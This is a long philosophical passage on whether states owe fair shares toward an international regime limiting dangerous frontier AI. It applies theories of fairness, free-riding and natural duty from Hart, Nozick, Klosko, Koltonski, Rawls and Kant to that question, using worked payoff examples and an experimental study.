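Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that if receiving a benefit is enough to create an obligation, it seems that anyone can impose obligations on anyone else. In one of his examples, some neighbours set up a public address system to entertain the area and then demand that everyone take a turn as disc jockey. In another, a gang throws books into people's houses and demands payment. Nozick thinks only those demanding payment are acting unfairly here, and it is hard to disagree.

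Hart's defenders answer with an example in which tigers threaten a village. The villagers propose to gather wood and build a fence. One of them refuses to help, although the fence will protect him too. His refusal looks unfair, even though he did not ask for the fence, just as the householders did not ask for the books. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists the features that distinguish cases like the fence from cases like the books, and we can check whether limits on dangerous AI share them.

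| | Thrown books | Public address system | Tiger fence | Limits on dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it worth its cost to each person or state? | Often not | Not to everyone | Yes | Probably to most states |
| Could the providers leave somebody out? | Yes | Not within earshot | No | No |
| Could they supply it only to those who want it? | Yes | Yes, by radio for example | No | No |
| Do they share the costs fairly? | No, the gang sets the price | Perhaps | Yes | That depends on the agreement |

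AI limits resemble the fence in the features that matter most to Nozick's objection. No state can decline a lower risk of an engineered pandemic, and the states that agree to the limits cannot restrict the protection to those who sign up. Products that members can withhold, such as private test results or a share of computing power, are more like the books, since members do not need to force them on anyone and then demand something in return.

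The comparison with the fence is weaker in two ways. The villagers all believe in the tigers, while governments disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is. Each villager also gives up about the same amount of wood, but the limits would require the United States or China to give up far more than Kenya.

Cullity sorts the cases by a different test, based on what would happen if everyone had to meet all demands of the same kind. In his version of Nozick's objection, a man leaves his shoes outside overnight, and elves repair them and leave a bill. If all such bills were binding, people would owe money for any unrequested service that was worth its price, and commerce would become so inefficient that nearly everyone would be poorer. But if all users of a shared resource had to do their fair share to save it, nearly everyone would gain. AI limits seem to pass this test. A government might worry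 about how many similar demands would follow, on pandemics, asteroids and the climate, but it would have to contribute only to schemes that left it better off.

Even if the villager acts unfairly, that alone does not entitle the others to force him to carry wood. They could build the fence without him and think less of him. Cullity adds that if the fishermen enforced their own complaint, they would be claiming a power that they rely on everyone else to leave to the police. States have no police force to take such a complaint to. A plan to isolate a country economically until it accepts AI limits therefore needs a further argument, such as the danger that the country poses to others.

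### Refusing what one receives anyway

Philosophers who think that only accepted benefits create obligations have to explain what it means to accept a benefit that arrives regardless. A. John Simmons, the best-known critic of Hart's principle, says that people accept such a benefit if they receive it knowingly and willingly, meaning that they know it comes from other people's cooperation and think it worth what they must contribute. A government that sincerely thought limits on AI were a waste of money would not have accepted them, so in Simmons's view it would owe nothing.

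Klosko, in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* (2014), thinks this makes refusal too easy. He holds that people can owe a contribution to a public good they have not accepted if the good is worth the burden it places on them, the scheme divides benefits and burdens fairly, and the good is indispensable to an acceptable life. His main examples are national defence, law and order, and environmental protection.

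To show why the sincerity of a refusal matters, Klosko imagines Beth, who will die without a new kidney. Members of an organ-sharing scheme offer her one and she refuses, but the doctors sedate her and transplant it anyway. She owes the scheme nothing, even though it saved her life. But if she wants the kidney, knows that the doctors will ignore a refusal, and refuses only to avoid joining the scheme, she does owe it something.

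People who turn down a public good are usually in Beth's second position, because they will get it whatever they say. Klosko therefore gives them an "alternative test", in which they must explain how they would manage if refusing actually stopped the benefit. A pacifist who objects to armed defence on religious grounds, and would accept the consequences of having none, could pass, but someone with no idea how to live without it probably could not.

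This test also applies to governments. One that refuses to support AI limits would have to explain what it would do if other countries dropped theirs. It might point to its own defences against cyberattacks and epidemics, the kind of work Leicht recommends for middle powers. That answer is reasonable for an attack on a hospital network, but much less so for a loss of control over AI that no country could contain alone. A government could also deny that the regime is indispensable. That claim is harder to refute than the same claim about national defence, because the regime would guard against a catastrophe that has not happened.

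Song (2023), in *Fairness, Benefits, and Voluntary Acceptance*, defends the acceptance condition against both Cullity and Klosko. He suspects that the stubborn fisherman seems unfair only because readers can't believe the man doesn't want a cleaner lake. So he describes someone whose refusal is easier to believe. A village can make its water safe only by filtering it through membranes from cows' stomachs, and everyone must spend a day a month slaughtering cows. A vegetarian who thinks this is as bad as murder would rather drink the polluted water, but the lake is the only source of water. She gets clean water and does none of the work, and Song doubts that she is being unfair.

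Cullity can reply that his principle exempts people who raise a legitimate moral objection to a scheme. Song then changes the case so that the woman finds the slaughter unbearable but doesn't claim that it is wrong. Her disgust might mean that she gets no net benefit. Song argues that to judge this, one has to weigh her health against her disgust by asking what she herself wants, all things considered, which is very close to asking whether she accepts the water given what it requires. He concludes that a scheme benefits people, in the sense that matters for fairness, only if they want what it provides enough to accept the burdens of taking part.

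This works well where people disagree about what is worth having, but less well where they agree about that and disagree about the facts. A government that dismisses the danger from AI usually thinks that its citizens' survival is not at stake, not that something else matters more, as the vegetarian values the cows above her health. If it is mistaken, the limits give it something it wants very much, without its knowing.

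Song would still excuse a government whose mistake was honest, but not one that had deliberately avoided finding out. He likewise does not excuse a neighbour who avoids reading the notices about a neighbourhood watch for fear of having to join. The UN's scientific panel makes it harder for governments to claim that they had no evidence, although it cannot make them agree on what the evidence means.

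Klosko and Song disagree less in practice than they appear to. Both would hold a government to its share if it privately wanted the limits and rejected them to save money. If a government sincerely rejected the limits for poor reasons, Klosko would probably still hold it to its share, but Song might not. Song says that people who sincerely see no value in masks during a pandemic may not be unfair, but still deserve criticism for exposing others to risk. The same criticism would apply to a state that hosts reckless developers, but not to one that has no developers and simply doesn't pay.

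### Can a state accept anything?

Simmons's condition depends on what goes on in someone's mind, and it isn't clear that states have minds. Lefkowitz (2011), in *The Principle of Fairness and States' Duty to Obey International Law*, keeps the condition and argues that states can meet it. He treats international law as a cooperative scheme in which each state gives up some opportunities but benefits because the others do too. On his account, fairness gives a state a moral duty to obey the law if, and only if, the state accepts this benefit. Acceptance requires a belief, which need not be true, that the state gains more from others' restraint than it loses through its own.

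States act only through their officials, so on Lefkowitz's account the officials' attitudes count as the state's when they act in their official roles. Finley (2021), in *The Principle of Fairness and Natural Duties*, raises several difficulties for this. Legislators may vote for a treaty to please a powerful committee chair or to win support for another bill, without believing that the treaty's benefits justify its burdens. If they vote for it for incompatible reasons, there may be no belief to attribute to the state. Lefkowitz acknowledges the problem but answers that officials can also agree, and that most of them probably do think international law is worth having, since its burdens on states are currently small compared with its benefits.

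Finley objects that a duty with this basis lapses when compliance becomes more burdensome, which is just when states are most tempted to free-ride. The objection is especially serious for AI. Limits on frontier development would burden the leading states heavily, so their officials would be the first to stop believing in the bargain. An election could also suddenly end a state's acceptance, even though the danger and other countries' restraint had not changed.

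Finley drops the requirement of acceptance for states and asks instead whether the scheme leaves the state better off. He judges this by how well the state does what people have states for, since he thinks a state's welfare matters morally only because of what it does for people. This avoids the puzzle about a state's mind. It also fits AI better, because people are safer under the limits whether or not their ministers believe in those limits.

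But this version has a problem that Lefkowitz's avoids. If a government's own view doesn't settle whether its country benefits, someone else has to judge, and for AI oversight that judgement depends on a disputed estimate of catastrophic risk. Few governments would let the United States or China decide how much safer they have become. Lefkowitz worries that states could lose control of their own affairs to neighbours who design a scheme and declare it good for everyone.

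The dispute matters less for benefits that members can withhold. Lefkowitz suggests that a state that goes out of its way to get the benefits of such a treaty may owe compliance, even if it never signed and thinks compliance too burdensome. A government that sought the regime's unpublished test results would be in this position, because it would have accepted a benefit much as a passenger does by boarding a bus.

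### Who should pay for a rainforest?

*Fairness, Free-Riding and Rainforest Protection* (Armstrong 2016) applies the principle to states without relying on acceptance. Ecuador's Yasuní National Park sits on close to 900 million barrels of oil, about a fifth of the country's reserves. In 2010 Ecuador offered to leave the oil in the ground if foreign governments, charities and individuals paid $3.6 billion into a UN-administered fund by 2023. By August 2013 the fund had received $13 million, and Ecuador abandoned the plan.

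Armstrong argues that the outsiders owed a share of the cost. Rainforests absorb and store carbon, which benefits every country, and no country can keep that benefit for itself. If a state with a rainforest bears the whole cost of protecting it, including the income it gives up by not logging or drilling, the other countries are free-riding.

Armstrong's simplest example has two countries that fish in the same lake. A methane leak on one side would kill all the fish, and the country on that side pays to cap it. He thinks the other country owes part of the bill, even though it didn't ask for the leak to be capped and its neighbour would have capped it for its own sake. He also separates what a state owes from whether it deserves blame. A country that honestly doesn't know it depends on somebody else's effort may be an innocent free-rider, and the right response is to tell it and ask for its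 share.

This argument depends largely on the fact that forests can absorb only so much carbon, so each country's emissions leave less room for everyone else's and increase the area that needs protecting. A country that emits and doesn't pay therefore raises the cost for those that do. Armstrong says that his argument is much easier to make for goods of this kind than for pure public goods, and he leaves open whether innocent ignorance weakens the duty when one person's use takes nothing from others.

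Protection against an AI catastrophe is not used up in this way. Extending it to Barbados costs nothing extra if nobody there is building frontier models. A country that hosts developers is different, because each new company or data centre gives the inspectors more to do. Such countries resemble the emitters, and Armstrong's reasoning applies most strongly to them. His reasoning is also more favourable to a poor country that objects to paying for protection against other people's models. Armstrong compares the principle to a tram fare, which passengers owe but people who merely enjoy the quieter streets do not. A poor country without developers seems closer to the people enjoying the streets. He also allows that poverty can reduce or cancel a duty to pay.

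More awkwardly, if Armstrong's view of lost income lets a country ask others to pay for the oil it leaves in the ground, perhaps it also lets the United States ask them to pay for the AI models it doesn't build. One might object that nobody should be paid for refraining from something dangerous. Armstrong replies that a duty to do something doesn't settle who bears its cost. If a village picks its ten strongest people to draw water against wildfires, he thinks the other villagers should make up the ten's lost earnings, though he wouldn't compensate a vandal for hours spent on community service.

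Frontier states have something in common with both. Only they can exercise the restraint, just as only the strong villagers can draw the water, but their own companies create the danger. The second point seems to matter more to the extent that those companies impose risks on people who never agreed to them. A developing country that gave up plans to build frontier models would have a better claim to compensation than a country whose companies had already created the danger.

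### Preventing an engineered pandemic

The closest parallel to frontier AI may be the danger of an engineered pandemic that governments could not contain. As with AI, the tools are becoming cheaper, and one country's lax controls can endanger all the others. Some oversight already exists under the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but has neither the money nor the staff to check that states comply.

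States could have three kinds of moral reason to do more. The first is their duty to protect their own citizens. This is often too weak to get a state to contribute, because the state still has the same incentives to hold back as it would if it acted from self-interest. The second is that they owe consideration to people everywhere, a view philosophers call moral cosmopolitanism. This gives states collectively a strong reason to prevent the catastrophe, but it doesn't determine how much Norway or Brazil should do.

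More specific reasons come from a state's relations with other states. A government that wants to lead its region can show this by acting early. A rich country can be asked to give more, and sooner, on the same grounds as a rich taxpayer. A country that benefits from what others have already done owes them something in return. These reasons might apply one after another. For example, if rich countries close their coal mines first and most producers follow, the few that keep mining come under moral pressure they didn't face at the start.

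The comparison with taxes appeals to a different principle of fairness from Hart's. It implies that the rich should pay because they can afford to, whether or not anyone else has paid. It can therefore help get a scheme started, provided there is another reason for the scheme to exist, such as the cosmopolitan one. Hart's principle supports the last duty in the sequence, which is to return what others have given.

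In all these formulations, a scheme exists before the duty of fairness arises. Hart gives a right to people who "have submitted" to restrictions, and Rawls speaks of the benefits of an arrangement already set up. Cullity's passenger needs others to buy tickets, and even Song's free-riders want something that a working scheme provides. Lefkowitz writes about law already in force. Finley discusses Italy's naval patrols to rescue migrants, which began after more than 300 people died in a shipwreck off Lampedusa in 2013. For simplicity, he supposes that the patrols also helped other EU countries control their borders, and he dates those countries' duty of fairness from the moment Italy started. Armstrong says that his argument is about sharing the costs of goods that somebody secures, and that he leaves aside duties to cooperate in securing them.

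A few governments have begun to fund some of the work an international AI oversight regime would do. Britain, for example, evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, and other countries learned something from the published results. But if Britain publishes such findings without asking anyone to share the cost, they are closer to a gift than to a shared scheme that members must contribute to. Nobody has yet made sacrifices for binding limits or a body to enforce them, so a free-rider would have none to exploit.

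## Can a state free-ride on something nobody has produced?

The argument from fairness applies today only if states already owe a contribution to a regime that nobody has built. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a serious objection to this claim, which is premise (3). When people are so reluctant to contribute to a good that they never produce it, they have a free-rider problem, but none of them is free-riding, because the good does not exist.

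Part of this question is only about how to use the term "free-riding". *Free riding* (Cullity 2013) gives the term two senses, and in both a free-rider takes or receives a benefit. A state that receives nothing might still be doing something wrong that deserves another name.

The objection concerns more than whether "free-riding" is the right word. Free-riders act unfairly because they take a privilege that they rely on others not to take. Where nobody contributes, nobody relies on others in this way. If nobody can complain about how anyone else has treated them, it is hard to see what the wrong would be. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia therefore leaves open the possibility of people bringing a catastrophe on everyone without any of them acting wrongly.

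Salomon (2025), in *What If Everyone Did That?*, agrees that nobody is being unfair in such a case. The question in his title is a good one to ask someone who drops litter in a clean street, since the street is clean only because the neighbours carry their rubbish home. But suppose that everyone in a town drives to work in a gas-guzzling car and no one has begun to cut emissions. One more driver is doing what everyone already does and isn't depending on anybody else's restraint, so Salomon thinks the driver isn't being unfair.

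The Stanford Encyclopedia allows an exception for people who come later. In a popular but speculative story, the Easter Islanders destroyed their own civilisation by using up their natural resources. If the story were true, islanders of the same generation, who all took as much as they liked, could not complain about one another. But the last generation could complain that earlier ones took more than their fair share of something that careful use would have preserved. The entry suggests that the same complaint applies to climate change.

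How far this applies to AI depends on what the present generation is using up. Some losses of safety are hard to reverse, even though safety is not a stock like timber. If a developer releases a dangerous model for download, for example, nobody can recall the copies. People born in 2040 could reasonably complain that the states that allowed this took the profits and left them the danger. But that complaint is against states that host developers. A state that hosts none has taken very little from future generations, even if it never pays for an inspector. The exception therefore does little to support (3) for most of the states that the argument from fairness is about.

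### Ten states and a regime

Suppose ten states would each gain 15 from a regime that works only if six of them pay 10 each. The regime costs 60 and is worth 150 to the ten together, and it protects all of them or none. Each state's fair share is 6, an equal split of the cost.

| What the states do | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of each non-payer | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | (none) | 0 | 0 |
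| Five are ready to pay, a sixth holds out, and the five keep their money | (none) | 0 | 0 |
| Five pay in advance and a sixth holds out | −10 | 0 | −50 |
| Six pay 10 each and four pay nothing | 5 | 15 | 90 |
| All ten pay 6 each | 9 | (none) | 90 |

When nobody pays, each state misses the 9 it would have had if all ten had shared the cost. But if one state accuses another of withholding 6, the other can reply that the accuser withheld 6 too. This differs from one litterer scolding another. The scolder is in no position to complain, but both litterers still treat the neighbours who keep the street clean unfairly. None of the ten states has done its part as those neighbours have, so none is treated unfairly when the others don't pay.

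Other people might still complain that the ten left them in danger, and the argument from justice allows that complaint. But it is not a complaint about fair play, because they would not be saying that anyone took advantage of their contribution.

Suppose that five states are ready to pay and a sixth holds out, even though a state that could count on the other five would get 15 for 10. *Public Goods* (2001), in the Encyclopedia of Ethics, explains that people who hold back usually reason that their money would be either unnecessary or wasted. In *Kantian Free Riding*, Wieland (2024) imagines one of a thousand fishers reasoning this way about cleaning up a lake.

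One fisher's contribution among a thousand is very unlikely to decide whether a joint effort succeeds, but one state's contribution among ten may be quite likely to. In an eighteenth-century passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher David Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each can see that the project will fail without him. A thousand people cannot, he wrote, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

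The sixth state may still hold out because four others have not committed either. If one of those four contributes instead, the sixth gets 15 rather than 5. If all five holdouts reason this way, no state gets anything.

It isn't obvious that the five ready states can complain. Five friends who want to hire a boat for six aren't wronged by a passer-by who doesn't want the trip and walks on. The sixth state's refusal looks more like a fault, because it wants the regime and thinks it worth the burden of joining, but holds out in the hope that another state will take on that burden. The other four holdouts share any such fault, since any one of them could have completed the regime.

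If the five have already paid and cannot get their money back, they have lost 10 each. They would have a much clearer complaint if the sixth had led them to expect its support, for example by calling publicly for the regime. But their complaint would then be that it misled them, not that it free-rode. The stubborn fisherman in Cullity's example, who won't help pay for a cleaner lake, is careful to say that he never misled the others into cleaning it.

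When six states pay and four do not, the principle of fairness applies in the ordinary way. The four have each withheld 6, or 24 in total, so each of the six has paid 4 more than its fair share. The six can object to this even though the regime works well without the other four.

The comparison with the previous case should make anyone who rejects (3) a little uncomfortable. The four free-riders have shifted 24 of the cost onto others, but the ten states together are as well off as if everyone had paid. The five holdouts have deprived the ten states of a total gain of 90. It would be strange if the free-riders were acting unfairly and the holdouts, who did far more damage, were not. This doesn't prove that the holdouts are unfair, since people can do great damage without unfairness. But it gives a defender of (3) a reason to look for a fault in them, and there are at least four possible ones.

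### Work already under way

One answer to the objection is that states have begun to build the regime, so there is already something to free-ride on. Britain pays for testing, and Finnish and Norwegian officials have worked to win support for the September call. Other states may benefit from these efforts without contributing.

Suppose that five of the ten states agree to share the cost of preparing for the regime and spend 2 each on methods for inspecting AI models. They publish the methods and ask the other five to contribute. The methods are useful straight away and worth 3 to every state. The preparations cost 10 in total, so each state's fair share is 1. Each of the five states that paid nothing has received 3 at the others' expense and owes 1.

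This debt is real, but it covers only the preparations. Nobody has yet spent the 60 that the regime itself costs, so under the principle of fairness, no state owes anything towards it. A state could pay its 1, do nothing more and still satisfy the principle.

Some preparations also produce no benefit until the whole project succeeds. Published test results help governments now, but months of negotiation may help nobody if the treaty fails. In that case, it is hard to see what the states that stayed out of the negotiations have gained from them.

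The debt would grow as states did more. If a few of them accepted binding limits on their own developers and the world became slightly safer, the others would start to owe something for that restraint. But states have done least to limit developers, which is likely to be the most expensive part of the regime. The answer therefore supports a duty to share the cost of today's institutes and research, but it doesn't show that states owe anything towards the regime those efforts are meant to lead to.

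### Waiting for others to pay

Only four of the ten states can have the regime without contributing, because it needs six contributors. If all ten wait, none of them benefits yet, but each acts as if it were entitled to be one of the four. A defender of (3) can argue that free-riding is wrong because the free-rider claims this privilege, and that a waiting state claims it whether or not anyone else contributes.

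In *Public Goods and Fairness* (2008), Cullity defends a similar view, that it can be wrong not to be prepared to pay for a public good even if one never receives it. If five of ten states are ready to pay but no sixth joins them, all ten may end up paying nothing, though only the holdouts were unprepared to pay. On this view, a state can do what fairness requires without spending any money, provided it would pay if enough others did.

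In practice it is hard to tell which governments are prepared to pay, because one that hopes for a free ride and one that is afraid of wasting its money both pay nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a further motive, the wish not to be a "sucker" whose contributions others exploit, which sometimes leads people to hold back even when contributing would leave them better off. A government could show that it was prepared to pay by signing a promise that took effect once five others had signed, and one that refused even this would need to explain why.

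It is less clear that being unwilling to contribute wrongs anybody. Suppose a woman waits at a bus stop, meaning to ride without a ticket, and the bus never comes. Her plan is not admirable, but the passengers who would have paid have no complaint against her.

Philosophers disagree about how much a free-rider's state of mind matters. *Kantian Free Riding* defines free-riders as people who refuse to do their part regardless of what others prefer. By that definition, a state could perhaps be at fault before anyone had contributed, because it could already be ignoring what other states want.

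Salomon tests this idea on Dalrymple, a farmer who wants to become a dentist. If everyone in her community gave up farming, there would be a famine. He thinks she does nothing unfair by leaving if most of her neighbours love farming. If they all long to leave too, they can fairly ask why she should be the one who goes. Now suppose her neighbours do love farming, but she would have left whatever they wanted. As he understands Wieland's view, she is then being unfair. Salomon thinks she may have a character flaw but still does nothing unfair, because her neighbours are in fact content.

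The ten states are more like the farmers who long to leave, since each would rather have the regime without contributing to it. It would therefore be unfair for four of them to free-ride while six contribute. But while nobody is contributing, no state is free-riding yet, and on Salomon's view we can criticise at most the attitude of states that hope to.

The bus stop comparison is imperfect because states that wait are part of the reason the regime doesn't exist, whereas the woman had nothing to do with the bus's failure to come. Cullity observes in a note to his 2008 paper that people's failure to be impartial between themselves and others can help explain why their group fails to do what it ought. So waiting states are answerable for their part in the group's failure as well as for their attitude, but only if the group ought to have acted in the first place.

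### How harshly people judge those who hold back

*Moral Judgments in Social Dilemmas* (Cubitt, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people's opinion of a free-rider depends on what others contribute. In the study, 538 students at the University of Nottingham read about two imaginary people, A and B, who each had 20 tokens. Each person could keep a token, which was worth £1, or put it into a joint project, where it was worth £1.50 split equally between them. Contributing a token therefore cost the contributor 25p and gained the other person 75p.

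B never contributed, while A contributed 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 tokens. If A contributed nothing, both ended up with £20. If A contributed all 20 tokens, A ended up with £15 and B with £35. Each student rated B's morality in all five situations on a scale from −50 (extremely bad) to +50 (extremely good). The students had no money at stake, because the researchers wanted the judgement of impartial observers.

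The researchers divided the students into four groups. Two groups read that A and B chose at the same time, and two read that B saw A's choice before choosing. Within each pair, one group read about people giving tokens to the project and the other about people withdrawing tokens from it, although the sums of money were identical.

| | A and B chose at the same time | B saw A's choice first |
|---|---|---|
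| Average rating of B when A contributed nothing | Negative | Positive |
| Average rating of B as A contributed more | Fell | Fell more steeply |
| Students who gave B the same rating throughout | 47% (giving), 53% (withdrawing) | 4% (giving), 5% (withdrawing) |
| Students who rated B lower the more A contributed | 39% (giving), 30% (withdrawing) | 88% (giving), 77% (withdrawing) |

The results for simultaneous choices support the idea that free-riding can be wrong even when nobody has contributed anything. On average, students thought badly of B even when A had contributed nothing either. B didn't know what A would do, and would have taken a share of whatever A put in. About half of the students gave B the same rating whether or not A had been generous, as one would expect if they were judging B's willingness to take without giving.

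But when B knew that A had contributed nothing, the students on average approved of B for doing the same. Cubitt and colleagues call this "ratting on a rat". States are closer to this case, since they can watch one another for years and each knows that the others have not accepted binding limits on frontier AI. If people judge states as the students judged B, they may not blame a state much for holding back when it can see that all the others are holding back too.

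The comparison with states has limits. The researchers suggest that students may have been pleased to see A get what he deserved, but a government that has not paid because it lacks assurance hardly deserves punishment. B's choice was also final, whereas a state that declines this year can join next year. Every token in the game did some good by itself, but the ten states get nothing until the sixth one pays, so nobody in the experiment was in the position of the five states that were ready to pay and found no sixth.

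The students also judged B more harshly for failing to give than for withdrawing everything. Cubitt and colleagues had expected the opposite. If people judged states the same way, they might blame a state that refused to pay for inspectors more than one whose companies made everyone less safe. That would be hard to defend, which is a good reason not to treat such ratings as a test of what is fair.

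### Paying afterwards

A different answer is that states owe nothing yet but will owe their share once others have built the regime. If six states pay 10 each, the other four can pay 6 each later. That 24 is enough to refund 4 to each of the six, so all ten have paid 6 and end up with a net gain of 9.

This seems right, though incomplete. It would be odd if a state could escape its share by arriving late. In *The Principle of Fairness, Political Duties, and the Benefit Proviso Mistake*, Koltonski (2016) describes neighbours who restart a disused water system before a man called Miller moves in. Miller uses the water without knowing where it comes from, because he is never at home and awake when the neighbours call, and a dog takes every notice they leave him. Koltonski thinks that Miller still owes a share. His ignorance excuses him for not contributing, but a good friend would tell him about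 the system so that he could start.

Miller's share is for the system's upkeep, and the example doesn't settle whether he also owes something for the work of restarting it. Latecomers to the regime can simply start sharing continuing costs such as inspectors' salaries, but the founders will also have paid to set it up and risked losing that money if too few states joined. Because the four latecomers took none of that risk, they could owe somewhat more than 6 each.

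A lack of restraint is even harder to make up for afterwards. Suppose several states limit their AI developers for three years, while another lets its companies continue without limits and then joins. The latecomer can pay its share of the inspectors' past wages, but it cannot give the other states back three years of development. If the same limits applied to everyone from then on, it would keep its lead. A fair settlement might need stricter limits for latecomers or compensation for the states that held back, and it is hard to imagine a leading state agreeing to either.

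Even with generous back payments, this answer doesn't establish (3). The debt arises only if enough other states go first, so it never arises when everybody waits, which is the situation (3) is about. The results would also be perverse. A state that stood aside while six others built the regime would owe 6, but it would owe nothing if it had persuaded the sixth to drop out, so that nobody built anything.

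Back payments can make waiting less attractive. If latecomers do pay, a state that waits while others build gains 9 instead of 15, which is no more than the founders gain. Waiting is still safer, because a founder can lose its 10 if the others don't follow. But a rule that latecomers must pay could make it easier to find six founders, and states could agree on it before anyone had paid anything.

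### Sharing a duty

Every answer so far has assumed that a state owes something in fairness because it benefits, or hopes to. Koltonski denies that benefit creates the duty. In one of his examples, a woman rides the bus without paying, on her way to bail out a friend. The bail is a substantial sum for her, and she would have been better off if she had never reached the police station. But she still owes the fare, because she used the bus to carry out her plan.

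Koltonski therefore replaces benefit with reliance. Under his principle of Justified Reliance, people who rely on a cooperative scheme for their own plans must share proportionally in the sacrifices of those who sustain it. He makes exceptions for cases with a special justification and cases where the others have wrongly taken away someone's chance to provide the good privately.

He illustrates the difference with neighbourhood concerts. Baltazar enjoys the music on his evening walk, but he would take the same walk without it. Muller, who runs a research firm, invites job candidates to dinner on concert nights so that the neighbourhood will impress them. Both benefit, but only Muller relies on the concerts, so only she owes a contribution. She would owe it even if the music put the candidates off.

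This changes which states would owe something once the regime existed. Under the usual principle, a state that lost more from the limits than it gained in safety would owe nothing. Under Koltonski's, it could owe a share if it had planned around the regime, for example by spending less on its own defences against dangerous AI. Koltonski's principle also affects what states owe for work already under way. If a government writes no safety standards of its own because it intends to copy those other countries are developing, it is in much the same position as Muller. A government that happens to be a little safer because of other countries' research is more like Baltazar.

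But Koltonski's principle depends on an existing scheme as much as Hart's or Rawls's does. People can share in the sacrifices of those who sustain a scheme only if somebody is making sacrifices, because a proportional share of none is zero.

He does discuss people who have yet to set up a scheme. He argues that people who live close together have an interest in being able to start such schemes, but that few would dare to if others were free to use the result without contributing, so their good-faith attempts to cooperate would fail. The five ready states are in this position. They can gain from his principle because, under it, the others will owe their share once the regime is running, but the principle doesn't oblige a sixth state to help them start it.

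Koltonski also considers a weaker rule, that people must contribute only if a scheme cannot succeed without them. He rejects it because almost nobody's contribution to a large scheme is necessary. Even in the ten-state example, where the sixth contribution is necessary, the rule would not oblige any of the holdouts to contribute. As Koltonski words it, the rule covers only people who rely on a scheme, and the sixth state has nothing to rely on yet.

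A more promising way to drop the requirement that free-riders benefit is to start with something states ought to do together. Suppose ten walkers find an injured stranger on a mountain path, and it takes six people to carry her down. None of them gains anything by carrying her. If six carry her and four walk behind, the six can still complain that the others left them all the work.

Suppose instead that five are willing to carry her and the others refuse. The stranger has by far the most serious complaint, but the five also have one, because they ought to get her to safety and the others are preventing it by refusing to do their share. The five friends with the boat had no such complaint against the passer-by, who had no duty to go on the trip. If all ten walk past, none of them can accuse the rest of taking advantage, but the stranger has a complaint against every one of them. In each of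 these cases, somebody has a complaint before anyone has lifted the stretcher.

Cullity seems to have this kind of fairness in mind in his 2008 paper. He explains in the notes that he aims to show that when there is something a group ought to do, requirements of fairness follow, not to give a full account of what groups ought to do. Unlike Koltonski's principle, these requirements would apply even if nobody had started.

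Ten states may be able to share a duty even though they have no common government. If ten walkers who had just met found an injured person who needed to be carried on a stretcher, few people would excuse them from helping because they had no leader or rules. They might first have to agree on who takes which corner. Similarly, states might first owe one another a serious effort to agree on what each should contribute, including talks about the regime's limits and costs.

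If states do have such a duty, a fair way of dividing it need not match how the benefits are divided. Suppose one of the ten states would gain only 4 from the regime. An equal share of 6 would leave it worse off, so on the usual principle it could not owe that much. If all ten share a duty to build the regime, that state might owe 6 anyway, as a walker might have to carry the stretcher and miss dinner. A very poor state might owe less than 6 however much it stood to gain, because an equal payment would burden it much more heavily.

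All this makes (3) defensible, but it considerably weakens the argument from fairness. That argument was supposed to show that states owe a share because they would benefit. In this version, fairness only divides a duty that states have for some reason other than benefit. If they have no such reason, the five ready states, like the five friends with the boat, can only hope that others want to join them.

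## The duty to create just institutions

The ten walkers ought to carry the injured woman down because she needs help, whether or not any of them gains by it. If states have a comparable reason to build the regime, they can owe one another a share of the work before anyone has begun. The argument from justice is meant to provide such a reason. Its premises are that justice requires the regime (4) and that states must help create the institutions that justice requires (5).

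### Rawls's natural duty

Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, describes a natural duty of justice with two parts. People must support just institutions that exist and apply to them. They must also help to bring about just arrangements that are not yet established, at least when this is possible "without too much cost to ourselves".

Rawls calls the duty natural because it doesn't depend on anything people have promised or accepted. A cruel person can't excuse himself by saying he never promised to be kind. People also owe natural duties to everyone, but obligations of fairness only to those they cooperate with. Rawls is mainly concerned with individuals, but he adds that one aim of the law of nations is to make states recognise natural duties in their conduct.

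To defend the duty, Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing what position they will have in it. They could choose a weaker duty that binds only those who have accepted an institution's benefits or promised to obey it. Rawls thinks they would gain nothing from this, since their other principles already protect their freedom. He thinks they would also trust one another less, because they couldn't easily tell who was bound, and people who are willing to do their part may hold back when they suspect that others won't do theirs. His example is disarmament, where mutual fear can keep even just people in permanent hostility.

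This is a good reason to comply with existing institutions but a weaker reason to build new ones, because there is nothing yet to keep stable. A defender of (5) can add that people who didn't know where they would be born would want others to have a duty to help, in case they were born somewhere without just institutions. This is a natural extension of Rawls's reasoning rather than part of it.

Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, uses a case to show that most people already believe in something like this duty. In 1985 French agents bombed the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour and killed an activist. French officials then hindered the New Zealand police, and many people believe they urged the agents to lie in court. This obstruction seems to have been a further wrong, although the officials had never promised to uphold New Zealand's courts and had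 probably gained nothing from them. Waldron concludes that everyone has a duty not to undermine just institutions, including those of other countries. This conclusion is weaker than (5), because leaving a court alone is much easier than helping to build one, but it does suggest that justice can bind a state that has neither consented nor benefited.

The limit on cost is harder to interpret because Rawls states it in two ways. In one passage, people must help create just arrangements when they can do so without "too much cost", and in another, when they can do so "with little cost". Paying for a few inspectors would fall within both limits, but giving up a large part of a country's economic growth would exceed the stricter one and perhaps both. On this reading, the duty is easiest to establish for states that would give up little by contributing, and these are the states whose contributions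 would matter least.

States that host frontier developers may also have a duty not to harm people abroad, though. Rawls thinks duties not to harm people usually outweigh duties to do them good, at least where the distinction is clear. Stopping their own companies from endangering foreigners is closer to refraining from harm than to doing good, so these states can't as easily refuse on the grounds that it is too burdensome.

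### Kant on leaving the state of nature

In the state of nature, people live without common laws or a judge to settle their disputes. Immanuel Kant claims in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a neighbour in this condition wrongs me even if he has never attacked me, because his lawlessness makes him a constant threat. I may therefore require him either to enter a legal order with me or to move away. Kant concludes that all people who can affect one another must belong to some civil constitution.

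This argument fits frontier AI rather well. A country whose companies train dangerous models without outside control threatens others before any accident happens, and neither side can move away. The argument would also explain why the duty to build an institution arises when the institution is missing, since that is when people threaten one another.

But Kant doesn't apply the argument to states in the same way. He calls peace an immediate duty and thinks each state should demand that others join it in a federation. Yet this federation would not subject its members to coercive laws, because states already have a legal constitution of their own and have "outgrown" coercion by others. Many readers think Kant wanted a world republic and settled for a league because states would not accept anything stronger.

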